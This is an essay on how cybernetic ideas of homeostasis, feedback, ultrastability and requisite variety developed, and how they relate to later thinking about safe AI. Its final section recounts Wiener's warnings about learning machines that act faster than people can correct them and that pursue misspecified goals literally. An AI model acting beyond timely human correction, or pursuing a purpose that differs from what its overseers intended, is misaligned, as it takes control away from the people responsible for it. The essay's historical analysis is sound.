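# How cybernetic ideals of homeostasis and harmony shaped later thinking about safe AI

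## What homeostasis and feedback are, and how cybernetics joined them

Cybernetics is the study of control and communication in animals, machines and societies. The American mathematician Norbert Wiener and his colleagues named the field in 1947. Its central idea is the feedback loop, in which the result of an action influences the next action. A thermostat works this way, and so does a person reaching for a pencil. The early cyberneticists thought the bodily processes that keep temperature or blood sugar within safe limits were loops of the same kind. In the following decades, ecologists, planners and writers of the American counterculture applied the idea to forests and national economies, and then drew from it the hope that people, machines and nature could keep one another in balance. Several of the same ideas now appear in research on safe artificial intelligence (AI), though the resemblance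 does not prove that they came from cybernetics.

### The stable interior of the body

Physiologists described self-regulation long before anyone had a general theory of it. The French physiologist Claude Bernard (1813–1878) found an early case in the liver. Chemists of the 1840s commonly held that plants make sugar and animals only break it down, but in 1848 Bernard and a chemist colleague reported that the liver contains a great deal of sugar. *Claude Bernard's route to the isolation of glycogen* (Jensen and Puissant, 2025) recounts how, in 1855, Bernard rinsed all the sugar out of a liver with cold water. He could not make his usual second measurement that day, and the next morning he found plenty of sugar in the same liver. Something in the tissue was turning into sugar. Two years later he isolated this substance, glycogen, which is the form in which the body stores glucose.

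From work like this, Bernard concluded that the tissues of a higher animal live in the blood plasma and lymph, which he called the internal environment, rather than in the outside world. In 1878 he wrote that the constancy of this environment is "the condition of free and independent life". Billman (2020), in *Homeostasis*, stresses that this makes stability the cause of free life, not a by-product of it. Bernard thought only birds and mammals had this free life. Plants, invertebrates and cold-blooded vertebrates, on his account, speed up and slow down with the weather.

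Walter Cannon, a physiologist at Harvard, coined the word *homeostasis* in 1926 for keeping vital variables within limits despite disturbances. He used the Greek for "similar" rather than "same" to allow for some variation. His example was blood sugar, for which he named no single correct value. *Rediscovering Bernard and Cannon* (Bechtel and Bich, 2024) reproduces his figures, which put the normal range at 70 to 130 milligrams per decilitre. Near the top of that range, glucose seeps into loose connective tissue under the skin and around the muscles, while the liver and muscles convert more of it into glycogen. Near the bottom, glycogen turns back into glucose. There is a margin of safety on either side, since serious symptoms appear only if the level falls to about 45, and excess glucose spills into the kidneys only above 180.

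### Governors, thermostats and anti-aircraft guns

Engineers, meanwhile, had long built self-correcting devices. The first known one, according to Bechtel and Bich, was a water clock of the second century BCE, in which a float opened and closed a valve to keep the flow constant. Wiener (1948), in *Cybernetics*, explains the principle with two later machines. A thermostat increases the supply of heat when the room is colder than its setting and cuts the supply when the room is warmer. James Watt's governor regulated the speed of a steam engine using two balls hung from a shaft that the engine turned. If the engine ran faster, the balls swung outward and upward and closed the steam valve; if it slowed, they sank and opened the valve.

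The target value in such a device is its *set point*. *Negative feedback* is a loop in which a deviation from the set point causes action that reduces it. In *positive feedback*, a deviation causes action that increases it, as when a microphone picks up sound from its own loudspeaker and a hum grows to a shriek.

Engineers' work on feedback loops and physiologists' work on the body came together through weapons research. Early in the Second World War, Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow worked on aiming anti-aircraft guns. Aircraft had become so fast that a gunner had to fire at where the plane would be when the shell arrived, so they tried to build a device that would forecast its path from tracking data. A forecast seemed worth attempting because a pilot under fire can dodge only within limits. Too sharp a turn would make the pilot black out or tear the plane apart, and pilots under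 the strain of combat tend to do what they were trained to do. But the better the device predicted smooth paths, the more easily small irregularities made it oscillate. In the end the military did not build such a device, and Pickering says flatly in *The Birth of Cybernetics* that the project did not succeed.

The anti-aircraft work also produced a theory of purpose. Gunner and pilot were both parts of the system, so Wiener and Bigelow needed to describe human action in the terms they used for machinery. They proposed that people, too, steer by negative feedback. Someone picking up a pencil moves so that the remaining distance to it keeps shrinking, without directing particular muscles. Engineers knew that a ship's steering engine will *overshoot* if it corrects too sharply and after a delay. The rudder goes past its target, the next correction sends it further past on the other side, and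 the swings grow until the mechanism fails. If human movement used the same kind of loop, some patients should show the same breakdown. Wiener and Bigelow asked Arturo Rosenblueth, a Mexican physiologist who had worked with Cannon, whether such a condition existed, and he answered at once that it was well known. Patients with damage to the cerebellum, at the back of the brain, are steady at rest, but when they try to drink from a glass of water, the hand swings more and more widely as it nears the mouth.

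Wiener counted this as a significant confirmation. It was an impressive successful guess, but it matched an analogy to a single symptom that physicians already knew. In 1946, Wiener and Rosenblueth carried out a more demanding test by studying a rhythmic muscle contraction in cats. Using methods that engineers had devised for faulty control systems, they calculated a rate of 13.9 contractions per second. The observed rates ranged from 7 to 30, mostly between 12 and 17. Wiener thought the agreement was excellent but held the results back for more experiments.

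*Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943) defined purposeful behaviour as behaviour that an observer may interpret as directed to a goal. It reserved the word *teleological* for purposeful behaviour controlled by negative feedback, in which the size of the remaining error guides what the object does next at each moment. A target-seeking torpedo qualifies, but a clock does not because, though orderly, it has no final condition towards which it moves. The definition was attractive because it let scientists speak of purpose again without supposing that a future event causes a present one.

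The definitions were loose in places. Taylor (1950), in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness*, observed that they count even a motionless object as showing "behaviour" if the things around it move. Rosenblueth and colleagues wrote that all purposeful behaviour may be considered to require negative feedback, but they also described a snake that strikes at a frog too fast for any signal from the frog to correct the strike. More importantly for what came later, their account explains how a system reaches a goal but not where the goal came from or whether it is a good one, so it treats the torpedo's goal and the thirsty patient's alike.

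From 1946 to 1953 the Josiah Macy Jr. Foundation sponsored ten small conferences at which these ideas spread. Asaro's *An historical essay on cybernetics* gives their title as "Circular Causal and Feedback Mechanisms in Biological and Social Systems". Each conference brought together about twenty people, including mathematicians, physiologists and psychologists, for two days of informal talks and shared meals. The anthropologists Gregory Bateson and Margaret Mead took part and pressed Wiener to apply the new science to social problems, but he did not share their hope. The name *cybernetics* comes from the Greek for "steersman", which is also, through Latin, the root of "governor".

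Wiener's book then made the link to physiology explicit. He wrote that the body must contain an assembly of thermostats, governors and automatic chemical controls fit for a large chemical plant, which together form its homeostatic mechanism. Bechtel and Bich argue that this account lost part of the physiologists' idea. Bernard and Cannon had asked what conditions an organism needs in order to live, and had found many overlapping processes that keep those conditions within a range. The cyberneticists replaced these with a single pattern, negative feedback towards a set point, which physiology textbooks now teach as if it were Cannon's. The argument is persuasive on the history, but the engineers' pattern is still useful because it can be written down and calculated.

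### The control law, and what delay does to it

The simplest rule for a regulator is

u = K(r − y)

Here *y* is the measured value of the variable, *r* is the set point, and *r − y* is the error. *K* is the *gain*, which sets how strongly the regulator responds to a given error, and *u* is the corrective action. A heater with a gain of 2 kilowatts per degree and a set point of 20 degrees delivers 2 × 3 = 6 kilowatts when the room is at 17 degrees. The physiologist H. T. Hammel published a law of the same form for body temperature in 1965.

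To see how the rule behaves over time, let *x* stand for the deviation from the set point, *y − r*, and suppose that at each step the regulator removes *k* times the deviation, where *k* combines the gain with the effect of each unit of action. Then

x(t+1) = x(t) − k x(t)

With *k* = 1.5 the regulator overdoes every correction by half. A deviation of 10 becomes −5, which becomes 2.5, then −1.25. The variable overshoots each time and settles anyway. Now let the correction arrive one step late, so that the regulator responds to the previous deviation instead of the present one:

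x(t+1) = x(t) − k x(t−1)

Nothing else changes. If the deviation has stood at 10 for two steps, the two systems run as follows.

| Step | Prompt correction | Correction one step late |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | −5 | −5 |
| 2 | 2.5 | −20 |
| 3 | −1.25 | −12.5 |
| 4 | 0.625 | 17.5 |
| 5 | −0.3125 | 36.25 |

The regulator overcorrects at step 2. The room is already 5 degrees too cold, but the regulator is still using the old reading of 10 degrees too warm, so it lowers the temperature by another 15 degrees. After that, the swings grow without limit. Rosenblueth and colleagues had described this effect in words. They wrote that poorly damped negative feedback turns positive for oscillations of certain frequencies, because the correction arrives when the system is already moving the other way.

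Without delay, each step multiplies the deviation by (1 − *k*), so the deviation dies away if *k* lies between 0 and 2. With one step of delay, a solution of the form zᵗ must satisfy z² − z + *k* = 0. Once *k* exceeds ¼, the roots are complex numbers of size √*k*, so the system oscillates, and the oscillation shrinks only if *k* is below 1. At *k* = 1.5, its amplitude grows by about 22 per cent per step. A delay of two steps lowers the limit on *k* to roughly 0.62. Wiener worked out a related case, a device that simply delays its input by a fixed time, and found that the strength of its feedback must stay below 1.

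A low gain also leaves the room further from its set point when heat is steadily lost. If the room loses one degree at every step, a prompt regulator with *k* = 0.5 comes to rest 2 degrees below the set point, where the heat it adds equals the heat lost. With *k* = 0.25, it comes to rest 4 degrees below. Raising the gain shrinks the gap, but the delay limits how high the gain can go.

### Four claims that are easy to merge

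Later writers often moved from "this system has feedback" to "this system will look after itself, and us". That step contains four separate claims:

1. A variable can be held steady.
2. A system finds its own steady state.
3. That state is good for the system's members.
4. Nobody needs to choose the set point.

Regulators can hold a variable steady within the limits on gain and delay just given, but we have to measure a particular regulator to know whether it will.

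A system that finds its own steady state may have no set point inside it. The leaky room, for example, settled at a temperature that was not set on the dial. Some physiologists think the body works largely in this way. Bechtel and Bich cite the physiologist Andrej Romanovsky, who found that the brain region supposed to act as the body's thermostat does not compare the actual temperature with a reference. He prefers the term "balance point" for the state in which many independent processes cancel out. *Population correlations do not support the existence of set points* raises the same doubt about blood glucose, Cannon's own example. Others think the body has set points that can move, so that in a fever it regulates itself to a higher temperature than usual. The British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby later built a machine that searched for its own stable state.

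Neither kind of steadiness implies that anyone benefits. A regulator can hold a room precisely at 5 degrees while the people in it are cold. *Harmony* means something stronger, that the parts of a whole adjust to one another to the benefit of all. This is plausible in a healthy animal because its tissues live or die together with the whole. The theory of feedback does not imply that the parts of other systems share their fate in this way.

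A householder chooses the set point of a thermostat, but a body seems to need nobody to choose its set points, which is probably why it was so appealing as a model for politics. In *The Problem of Regulation in the Organism and in Society*, the French philosopher Georges Canguilhem (2012) explained why the model fails there. Doctors may disagree about a patient's diagnosis or treatment, but nobody disputes the aim, which is a healthy organism of the same species. In a society, people of good will can usually agree that child labour or police abuse is an evil. They disagree about what a healthy society would be, so one person's remedy seems to another worse than the evil it is meant to correct.

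Cannon himself had extended homeostasis to society in the epilogue of *The Wisdom of the Body* (1932), which he devoted to "social homeostasis". As evidence, he wrote that conservatism provokes radical revolt, which brings conservatism back, and that lax government lets in reformers whose strictness soon makes people restless. Canguilhem thought the epilogue was the weakest part of the book. The evidence is also weak by the engineers' own standards, because such swings could mean either that a society is settling down or that it is correcting itself too hard and too late.

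## Ashby's self-stabilising machine and the laws of regulation

A thermostat keeps a room comfortable only if somebody has wired it correctly. If one connection is reversed, it heats a room that is already too hot. W. Ross Ashby, who directed research at the Barnwood House hospital in Gloucester, wanted to know how a nervous system gets its connections right when nobody wires it. A kitten meeting its first fire may spit at it, stalk it or walk almost into it, but it soon learns to sit close enough to keep warm without being burned. Ashby thought no part of a brain could be correct on its own. Pushing the tongue between the teeth is harmless while the jaw is opening but painful while it is closing, so whether the nerve cells that move the tongue are acting correctly depends on what those that move the jaw are doing. He looked for a machine whose parts could come to fit one another without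 a designer specifying each of them, and in March 1948 he completed one, the homeostat.

### Four magnets and 390,625 wirings

*Design for a Brain* (1952) describes Ashby's homeostat as four identical units, each with a pivoted magnet that could swing to either side of a central position. A wire on the magnet dipped into a trough of water with an electrode at each end and picked up a voltage that depended on the magnet's position. The unit turned this voltage into a current proportional to the magnet's deviation from the centre and sent it to all four units, including itself, where it ran through a coil and pushed the magnet. Each of the sixteen connections had two adjustable settings, one for the direction of the push and one for its strength.

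With some settings, the magnets moved to the centre and returned there whenever Ashby pushed one aside. With others, their swings grew until the magnets reached the ends of their range.

Ashby then gave each unit a rotary switch with 25 positions. Each position set the unit's connections to different values, which he took from a printed table of random numbers. When a unit's magnet swung about 45 degrees from the centre, a relay moved the unit's switch on by one position, and then again every two or three seconds for as long as the magnet stayed out. The four switches allowed 25⁴ = 390,625 combinations. They stepped through their positions in a fixed order, so the only randomness in the search came from the values.

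In the simplest test, Ashby connected one unit to itself and reversed the connection while it was running. The magnet ran past its limit, the switch moved once, and the new setting happened to bring the magnet back. When he reversed the connection again, three settings failed before the fourth worked.

Using two units of his machine, Ashby reversed the effect of the first on the second by hand. The first unit's switch then stopped at a setting that reversed the effect of the second on the first, so the two reversals cancelled out. A student using a microscope for the first time has to make a similar adjustment, because the image moves the opposite way to the slide. The student is clumsy at first but after a few days no longer notices the reversal.

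In one test, Ashby added a complication he had not thought of while building the machine. He joined two of the magnets with a light glass fibre so that they had to move together. This made the system unstable, and the switches moved until they reached a combination that kept it stable with the fibre in place. When he gently lifted the fibre away, the system became unstable again because the new wiring depended on the constraint.

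Ashby compared the homeostat with an autopilot. If a mechanic connects an ordinary autopilot to the ailerons in reverse, it increases every roll until the aircraft crashes. A homeostat in its place would increase the roll only until it passed a limit, and would then change its own connections.

### The two loops of an ultrastable system

Ashby called such a system *ultrastable*, meaning that it changes its own wiring until its vital variables return within limits. It has two feedback loops. In the inner loop, the magnets continuously push one another, and if the wiring is right they settle after each small knock. The outer loop changes the wiring, but only when a magnet crosses its limit. It keeps changing the settings until the magnets stay within their limits, without registering what went wrong or how close a setting came to working. In lecture slides on Ashby's work, Di Paolo (2006) matched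 the inner loop to small, frequent impulses and the outer loop to occasional lasting changes in conditions, such as a reversed connection.

Small disturbances also improve the wiring a homeostat ends up with. A wiring that only just works may let the magnets settle near their limits, where the next small push sends one past its limit and the switch discards the wiring. The wiring that remains after many disturbances therefore tends to hold the magnets well away from their limits.

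Ashby believed that animals adapt in the same way. One of his examples was *Stentor*, a single-celled pond animal that the zoologist H. S. Jennings had observed under a stream of carmine particles. The animal bends aside, then briefly reverses the current that brings it food, then contracts into its tube, and if the particles still come, it tears itself loose and swims off. This looks like trial and error, but Jennings also reported that the reactions usually come in the same order, which suggests an inherited repertoire more than a random search.

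Ashby argued more generally that if an animal behaves regularly in one way and later regularly in another, something inside it must have changed and then stayed constant. This is hard to dispute for any mechanism that obeys fixed laws, but it does not show that random trials produced the change. Ashby conceded that there was almost no direct evidence for such internal switches.

Ashby also acknowledged the homeostat's limits. It lost its old adaptation whenever it found a new one, whereas a child who learns two times three does not forget two times two. It could not avoid a sudden danger that gave no warning, because it changed its wiring only after a variable had gone too far. The switch also had to pause between trials long enough for a good setting to work, but not so long that a bad one did damage.

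Another failure, more important for later hopes about self-regulation, arises because the outer loop responds only to the limits its builder has given it. Ashby warned that if those limits do not match what the system needs, it may seek "an inappropriate goal" or do nothing while its vital variables approach danger. He compared this with a seven-year-old girl who felt no pain. Her mother had several times smelt burning flesh and found her leaning against the hot stove. The girl could learn, but she lacked the signal that should have started the learning. Likewise, if Ashby had set the relays to act whenever a magnet came near the centre, the homeostat would have been just as ultrastable, but it would have rejected every wiring that centred its magnets and kept one that pinned them to the edge.

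### Why a large homeostat would never settle

Ashby estimated how much work ultrastability could save a designer, and three chapters later he showed why this saving is mostly unavailable. To stabilise an ordinary system of a thousand variables, somebody has to set at least a thousand quantities correctly. He estimated that an ultrastable system of that size needs only about six specifications, because its search supplies the rest.

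Suppose each of *n* variables has a probability *p* of settling in any second. If all of them affect one another, a wiring is useful only if it settles them all at once, and the average wait is (1/*p*)ⁿ seconds. If they can settle one after another, and each stays settled while the next is tried, the average wait is *n*/*p* seconds. If they are separate and can all be tried at once, the wait is shorter still. With *p* = 1/2 and one trial a second, the average waits are as follows.

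| Variables | All at the same moment | One after another | Separately, until the last settles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16 seconds | 8 seconds | about 4 seconds |
| 20 | 12 days | 40 seconds | about 6 seconds |
| 100 | 4 × 10²² years | 200 seconds | about 8 seconds |
| 1,000 | 3 × 10²⁹³ years | 33 minutes | about 11 seconds |

Ashby worked out only the case of 1,000 variables. His figure of about 8 minutes for them to settle one after another is wrong, apparently because he multiplied by *p* where his formula divides by it, but the error doesn't affect the argument. He illustrated the argument with a crystal growing in a solution. If billions of molecules had to fall into place simultaneously, no visible crystal would ever form. One can form because each molecule that happens to arrive at the right angle stays there while the others keep moving.

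The calculation is rough, and Ashby said that an exact one was impossible. It treats the chances as independent, which is odd for variables that all affect one another. It also depends on the outer loop's crude signal, which counts a wiring that settles 99 variables out of 100 as a failure, just like one that settles none. The machine therefore cannot build on a near miss. The calculation would not apply to a search that could measure partial success.

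Ashby's remedy was to loosen the connections between parts. A machine made of separate ultrastable parts adapts quickly and keeps what it has gained, but it cannot do anything that requires the parts to work together. A learner driver, for example, has to coordinate hands and feet but must also learn to change gear without steering towards the pavement. Ashby concluded that an adaptive system needs partial and temporary independence among its parts, and he spent the rest of the book on how this might arise. The ecologist Robert May later found a related limit on the stability of large, densely connected ecosystems. This was a difficulty for anyone who hoped that a whole society might find its own balance, because blind adjustment becomes less likely to succeed as the parts of a system become more densely connected.

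### Only variety can destroy variety

Even a correctly wired regulator is limited by how many different responses it can make. Ashby derived this limit in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956) from a two-player game. One player chooses a disturbance. The other learns what it is, then chooses a response, trying to keep the outcome the same every time. A table sets the outcome for each combination of disturbance and response. The one below has eight disturbances and two responses.

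| Disturbance | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome of response α | a | b | c | d | e | f | g | h |
| Outcome of response β | b | a | d | c | f | e | h | g |

If the second player always gives the same response, the eight disturbances lead to eight different outcomes, because no letter repeats within a row. Answering α to odd numbers and β to even ones gives a, a, c, c, e, e, g, g, which is four outcomes. No strategy can produce fewer, because each letter appears at most once in each of the two rows. A letter can therefore be the outcome for at most two disturbances, so eight disturbances need at least four letters. In any such table, *r* disturbances and *c* responses leave at least *r*/*c* outcomes.

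The result also holds when the disturbances are not equally likely. *Entropy*, written *H*, measures uncertainty in bits, and eight equally likely possibilities have an entropy of log₂ 8 = 3 bits. Let *D* be the disturbance, *R* the response and *E* the outcome, and write *H*(D|R) for the uncertainty about *D* that remains when *R* is known. There are two ways of adding up the uncertainty about *D* and *R* together:

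H(D) + H(R|D) = H(R) + H(D|R)

The rule that no outcome repeats within a row means that, for a fixed response, the outcome is at least as uncertain as the disturbance, so H(D|R) ≤ H(E|R). And H(R) + H(E|R), the joint uncertainty of response and outcome, cannot exceed H(R) + H(E). Putting these together gives

H(E) ≥ H(D) + H(R|D) − H(R)

Since H(R|D) cannot be negative, it follows that

H(E) ≥ H(D) − H(R)

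This is the law of *requisite variety*, which Ashby summarised as "only variety can destroy variety". In the example, 3 bits of disturbance minus 1 bit of response leave 2 bits of outcome, or four equally likely letters. If the response is partly random, H(R|D) is above zero and the limit rises, because variety in the response that does not depend on the disturbance cannot counteract it.

One of Ashby's exercises applies the law to a ship. The bridge can order one of nine engine speeds every five seconds and one of fifty rudder positions every second, a total of about 6.3 bits a second. Experience shows that this is normally enough to keep the ship safe, so the wind, traffic and shoals that threaten it must normally create disturbances at no more than that rate.

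Meeting the law's minimum doesn't guarantee success, because a regulator may have enough responses and still choose the wrong one. The condition on the table also matters. A tortoise's shell turns many different blows into the same harmless outcome without any response from the tortoise, and Ashby gave an extended formula that subtracts the variety the environment absorbs in this way. He was less careful when he applied the law to politics. He wrote that Hitler's power to regulate Germany amounted to "just 1 man-power, and no more". This ignores the officials who acted on Hitler's orders, whose responses also count, though Ashby did add that the statement would have to be tested in the future. *The Agent Use of Agent Beings* (2026) applies both requisite variety and ultrastability to AI agents.

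The table does not show which outcome anybody should want. Ashby wrote that throughout the book "outside considerations have already determined what is to be the goal". He also pointed out that if a controller chooses the target and a perfect regulator holds it, the controller has complete control of the outcome, whatever the disturbances. Better regulation therefore gives more power to whoever sets the target, a consequence that later enthusiasts for self-regulation seldom mentioned.

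### Must a good regulator contain a model?

The regulator in the game did well because it had information about the disturbance before responding. Ashby and Roger Conant, an engineer at the University of Illinois, studied the difference this makes. A regulator that reacts only to errors must let some error occur first, so it can never hold the outcome perfectly constant. A cow's body can respond before the error occurs. When ice-cold air blows past the cow, nerves in its skin detect the cold, and its brain temperature rises without falling first.

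*Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System* (Conant and Ashby, 1970) proves a narrower theorem than its title suggests. The system's states occur with known probabilities, and the state and the regulator's response together determine the outcome. Conant and Ashby call a regulator optimal if it minimises the entropy of the outcomes. They prove that the *simplest* optimal regulator always gives the same response to the same state.

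The proof has two steps. First, suppose that in some state an optimal regulator sometimes makes one response and sometimes another, and that these lead to different outcomes. Shifting some probability towards whichever outcome is already more common overall would make the outcomes less evenly spread and lower their entropy, so the regulator could not have been optimal. All the responses it makes in a given state must therefore lead to the same outcome. Second, the regulator can use just one of those responses without changing the outcome, which gives a fixed rule that assigns one response to each state.

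Conant and Ashby count this rule as a model. In the table of eight disturbances, the best possible rule is "α for odd, β for even", which records only one bit about a system with eight states. If α led to the same outcome in every state, the simplest optimal regulator would always respond with α, and that would count as a model too. The proof also does not apply to every good regulator, since one that tosses a coin between two equally good responses is optimal without following a fixed rule. Conant and Ashby admitted this and called such regulators unnecessarily complex, but their paper's title omits the qualification. *A straightforward explanation of the good regulator theorem* quotes the researcher John Wentworth, who thought it might be "the most misleading title and summary I have ever seen on a math paper".

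The word "good" is also misleading. Conant and Ashby began with a set of good events, such as safe landings at an airport, and then replaced it with low entropy in the outcomes. By that measure, a heating system that keeps a cold room at exactly 5 degrees is perfect, because the temperature never varies.

One way to repair the theorem is to make the regulator store what it learns before it knows which task it will face. It then has to keep every fact about the system that could change its best response to some possible task, and that memory can reasonably be called a model. In *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) instead changed what having a model means. They define a *good set* of states, such as those in which a room is between 19 and 25 degrees, and call an agent a good regulator if, from some starting point, it and its environment never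 leave that set. They prove that an observer can always interpret such an agent as having beliefs about its environment and updating them consistently as it receives new information from its sensors.

This theorem covers every good regulator, but the beliefs an observer attributes to a regulator may be trivial. An observer may credit a doorstop that holds a door open with the belief that the door is in one of its permitted positions, but this belief never changes. Beliefs that change with evidence, like those of a detective who rules out suspects one at a time, are more worth studying. Virgo and colleagues therefore reject Conant and Ashby's advice that a designer must always begin by building a model. In their account, the designer or observer, not the agent, supplies the good set, and another observer could supply a different one.

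A stronger result holds for agents that can pursue many goals. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, showed how to extract a model from such an agent by giving it choices. Suppose a door opens on 70 per cent of pushes. The agent must choose between two goals for its next 100 pushes, that the door opens at most *k* times or that it opens more than *k* times, and its first action commits it to one of them. A competent agent takes the likelier goal, so its choice switches when *k* is near 70. Whoever asks the questions can then read the door's probability from the agent's behaviour alone. If *P* is the true probability, *n* the length of the longest sequence of subgoals the agent can handle, and *δ* its failure rate relative to the best possible agent, the error in the estimate is at most

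√[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

For the door and an optimal agent, the error bound is 0.1 at *n* = 43 and 0.01 at *n* = 4,201. An agent with a failure rate of one half needs only about twice as many steps for the same accuracy. Even a fairly unreliable agent must therefore have learned an accurate model of its surroundings if it can pursue very long sequences of goals.

The theorem assumes that the agent never acts at random and can observe its environment completely. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removed both assumptions and reduced the range of goals the agent has to master. Agents that care only about the immediate result of their next action remain an exception, since Richens and colleagues proved that even a perfect one need not reveal anything useful about the probabilities in its environment.

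*What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) presents the old slogan as the classical statement of why competent agents need world models, and *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) cites it for the claim that a good decision-maker must have a good model of what it controls. Both are documented borrowings from cybernetics. The 2025 theorem supports the claim much better than the 1970 theorem does for agents with long-range goals. The claim is true of a thermostat only if a model as empty as the doorstop's counts as a model.

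## Early doubts that societies and thinking machines regulate themselves

Wiener thought that large modern societies regulate themselves badly. In the last chapter of the 1948 book that gave cybernetics its name, he counted the "extreme lack of efficient homeostatic processes" among the most surprising facts about the body politic. Twelve years later, he warned that people might also fail to keep control of machines that learn.

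### Why a market may never settle

Wiener disputed the belief that free competition is itself a homeostatic process, in which every trader's attempts to sell high and buy low stabilise prices and benefit everyone. He argued that a market is a game of the kind John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern had analysed in 1944, in which each player seeks the greatest reward with complete intelligence and no scruples. The theory often gives a definite line of play for two players, but when there are many, they gain by forming coalitions, which do not last.

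Wiener gave no worked example, but a simple one is three players dividing 100 dollars by majority vote. Anna and Ben agree to take 50 each. Carl, who has nothing, offers Ben 60 and keeps 40. Anna then offers Carl 50, which leaves Ben with nothing. No division is stable, because at least one player always holds some money, and the other two can vote to keep their own shares and split that player's money between them.

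Wiener concluded that there is "no homeostasis whatever." He thought even if the players grew tired of cheating and agreed to live in peace, the greatest reward would go to whoever chose the right moment to break the agreement. He saw the same instability in business cycles, dictatorships and revolutions, and wars that everyone loses.

Wiener was right that competition does not guarantee stability, but he went too far in implying that markets never produce any. The three players are voting on how to divide a fixed sum, whereas traders exchange goods that they value differently and can refuse a bad offer. In 1963 the economists Gérard Debreu and Herbert Scarf proved that in an idealised market, once prices balance supply and demand, no group of traders can do better by leaving to trade among themselves. But a market may not reach those prices. Scarf had shown in 1960 that if each price rises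 when demand exceeds supply and falls when supply exceeds demand, the prices in some simple economies circle the balance point for ever.

### Small communities and the control of communication

Wiener admitted that few people are as clever and ruthless as von Neumann's players. He thought most people are reasonably intelligent about what they see for themselves and reasonably generous towards suffering in front of them, so small, close-knit communities do regulate themselves. In a country village, people look after the unfortunate, maintain the roads and forgive someone who has offended once or twice, because they will all have to go on living together. A habitual cheat meets disapproval everywhere and eventually has to leave.

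In a large society the powerful can avoid this correction. Wealth protects them from hunger, anonymity from public opinion, and libel laws and ownership of the press from criticism. Wiener considered control of the means of communication the most important of these obstacles to homeostasis. He held that a community extends only as far as information passes effectively between its members. Well-informed people may know very little as a group if none of them notices and acts on what the others do.

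Wiener saw three pressures on newspapers, radio and publishing. More profitable outlets drive out less profitable ones, a small wealthy class owns those that remain and naturally expresses its own opinions, and people who want power seek control of them. A country newspaper may still gather village gossip itself, but it buys its national news and political opinions ready-made. The system that should do most to keep society steady therefore belongs to the people with the most to gain from unsettling it, and Wiener concluded that the state is stupider than most of its components.

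Wiener's evidence for these claims was general observation. He proposed measuring a group's autonomy by comparing the number of decisions that enter it from outside with the number made inside, but he reported no such measurements. His village is also a doubtful model of harmony. The pressure that drives out a cheat can just as easily drive out somebody with an unpopular religion, and he wrote that customs that seem repugnant to outsiders generally have homeostatic value.

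### False hopes for a science of society

Some of Wiener's friends hoped that cybernetics would cure these faults, as Bateson and Mead had urged. They argued that people controlled their material surroundings far better than their societies, so the main task was to extend the methods of natural science to anthropology, sociology and economics. Wiener thought they had come to believe this was possible because they believed it was necessary. He compared optimists about social homeostasis to mice who want to bell the cat, because none of them could say who would do it or how to stop ruthless power from returning to the people who most wanted it.

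Wiener also had a scientific objection. The exact sciences succeed where the observer and the thing observed hardly affect each other. An astronomer cannot move a star, and a physicist usually measures the average behaviour of enormous numbers of atoms. But investigating the stock market is likely to upset it, and Wiener doubted that any community was quite the same after an anthropologist had studied it.

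Social records are also too short for the method Wiener used to predict an aircraft's path, which relied on statistics from many earlier flights. If a business cycle lasts ten years, a century of records contains only ten cycles. The error in an average shrinks with the square root of the number of cases, so halving it would take four times as many cycles, or four centuries of records, and the economy would hardly stay the same for that long.

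This argument works better against exact forecasting than against feedback. A thermostat can work without a theory of the weather, and a government could likewise respond to unemployment without predicting it, provided it received honest figures and acted in time. But according to Wiener's account of the press, a large society could not count on honest information.

### Machines that people cannot correct in time

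In a lecture in Chicago in December 1959, Wiener turned from societies to machines. In the published version, *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960), he argued against the common belief that a machine can produce only what people have put into it. He thought this belief led people to assume that they could always step in and change what a machine was doing.

His main counterexample was a program for playing draughts (checkers), written by Arthur Samuel at the computer company IBM. As Wiener described it, the program gave each possible move a score of the form

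score = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + w₃f₃ + …

Each *f* measured a feature chosen by the programmer, such as the number of pieces in the resulting position or their freedom to move, and each *w* was the weight given to that feature. From time to time the program stopped playing and used its record of past games to look for the weights that best distinguished wins from losses. It then played on with these new weights, which the programmer had not chosen. After 10 to 20 hours of this, it could beat its programmer.

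Such a machine can be dangerous merely by being faster than its operators, even if it is no more intelligent. People may in principle be able to understand and criticise everything it does, but their criticism may come long after it could have made a difference. Wiener compared this with a driver whose car hits a wall before he can react to what he sees. A person is the slow part of this feedback loop, and in the engineers' feedback loops, late corrections made the swings worse.

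An off switch does not solve this problem. Wiener pointed to patients with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles and motor nerves may be sound. They cannot stand up because they get no signals from their muscles and tendons about the position they are in. Similarly, an operator who can stop a machine may not know when to do so. Wiener also recalled the sorcerer's apprentice, who enchants a broom to carry water and is close to drowning when his master returns. If the boy had needed to look up the counter-spell in his master's library, he might have drowned before finding it.

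A machine can also do harm by carrying out its instructions correctly. Suppose a manufacturer programs a bottle factory for maximum productivity. The factory may make so many unsaleable bottles that he goes bankrupt before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. His instructions didn't account for sales or limit the number of bottles.

Wiener feared the same mistake in nuclear war. A machine learning when to launch missiles would have to learn from war games, because enough real wars to teach it would probably wipe out humanity. If the rules for winning these games did not match what a country wanted, the machine might win on points and sacrifice the country's survival.

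Wiener found the pattern in old stories about wishes. In W. W. Jacobs's "The Monkey's Paw", a father wishes for £200. Soon an official from his son's factory comes to tell him that the machinery has killed his son and that the company is sending £200 as consolation. The father gets exactly what he asked for. Wiener had used this idea since at least 1949, when, according to Pessimists Archive's *The Original AI Doomer*, he wrote in an unpublished newspaper article that machines would do what we ask them to do, not what we ought to ask.

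Wiener concluded from these cases that if people cannot interfere with a machine once it has started, they must be sure that its purpose is the one they really want and "not merely a colorful imitation of it". AI safety writers would rediscover this demand decades later. People who can watch a machine and interrupt it can correct a badly chosen purpose as they go, but without that ability the advice is hard to follow, since the bottle manufacturer discovers his mistake only when he sees the unsold bottles. The only method Wiener gave for checking a purpose in advance was to use the full strength of one's imagination. He thought this was difficult even for scientists, because fifty years in the development of science are like a day in a person's life, and no individual sees much of what follows from his work.

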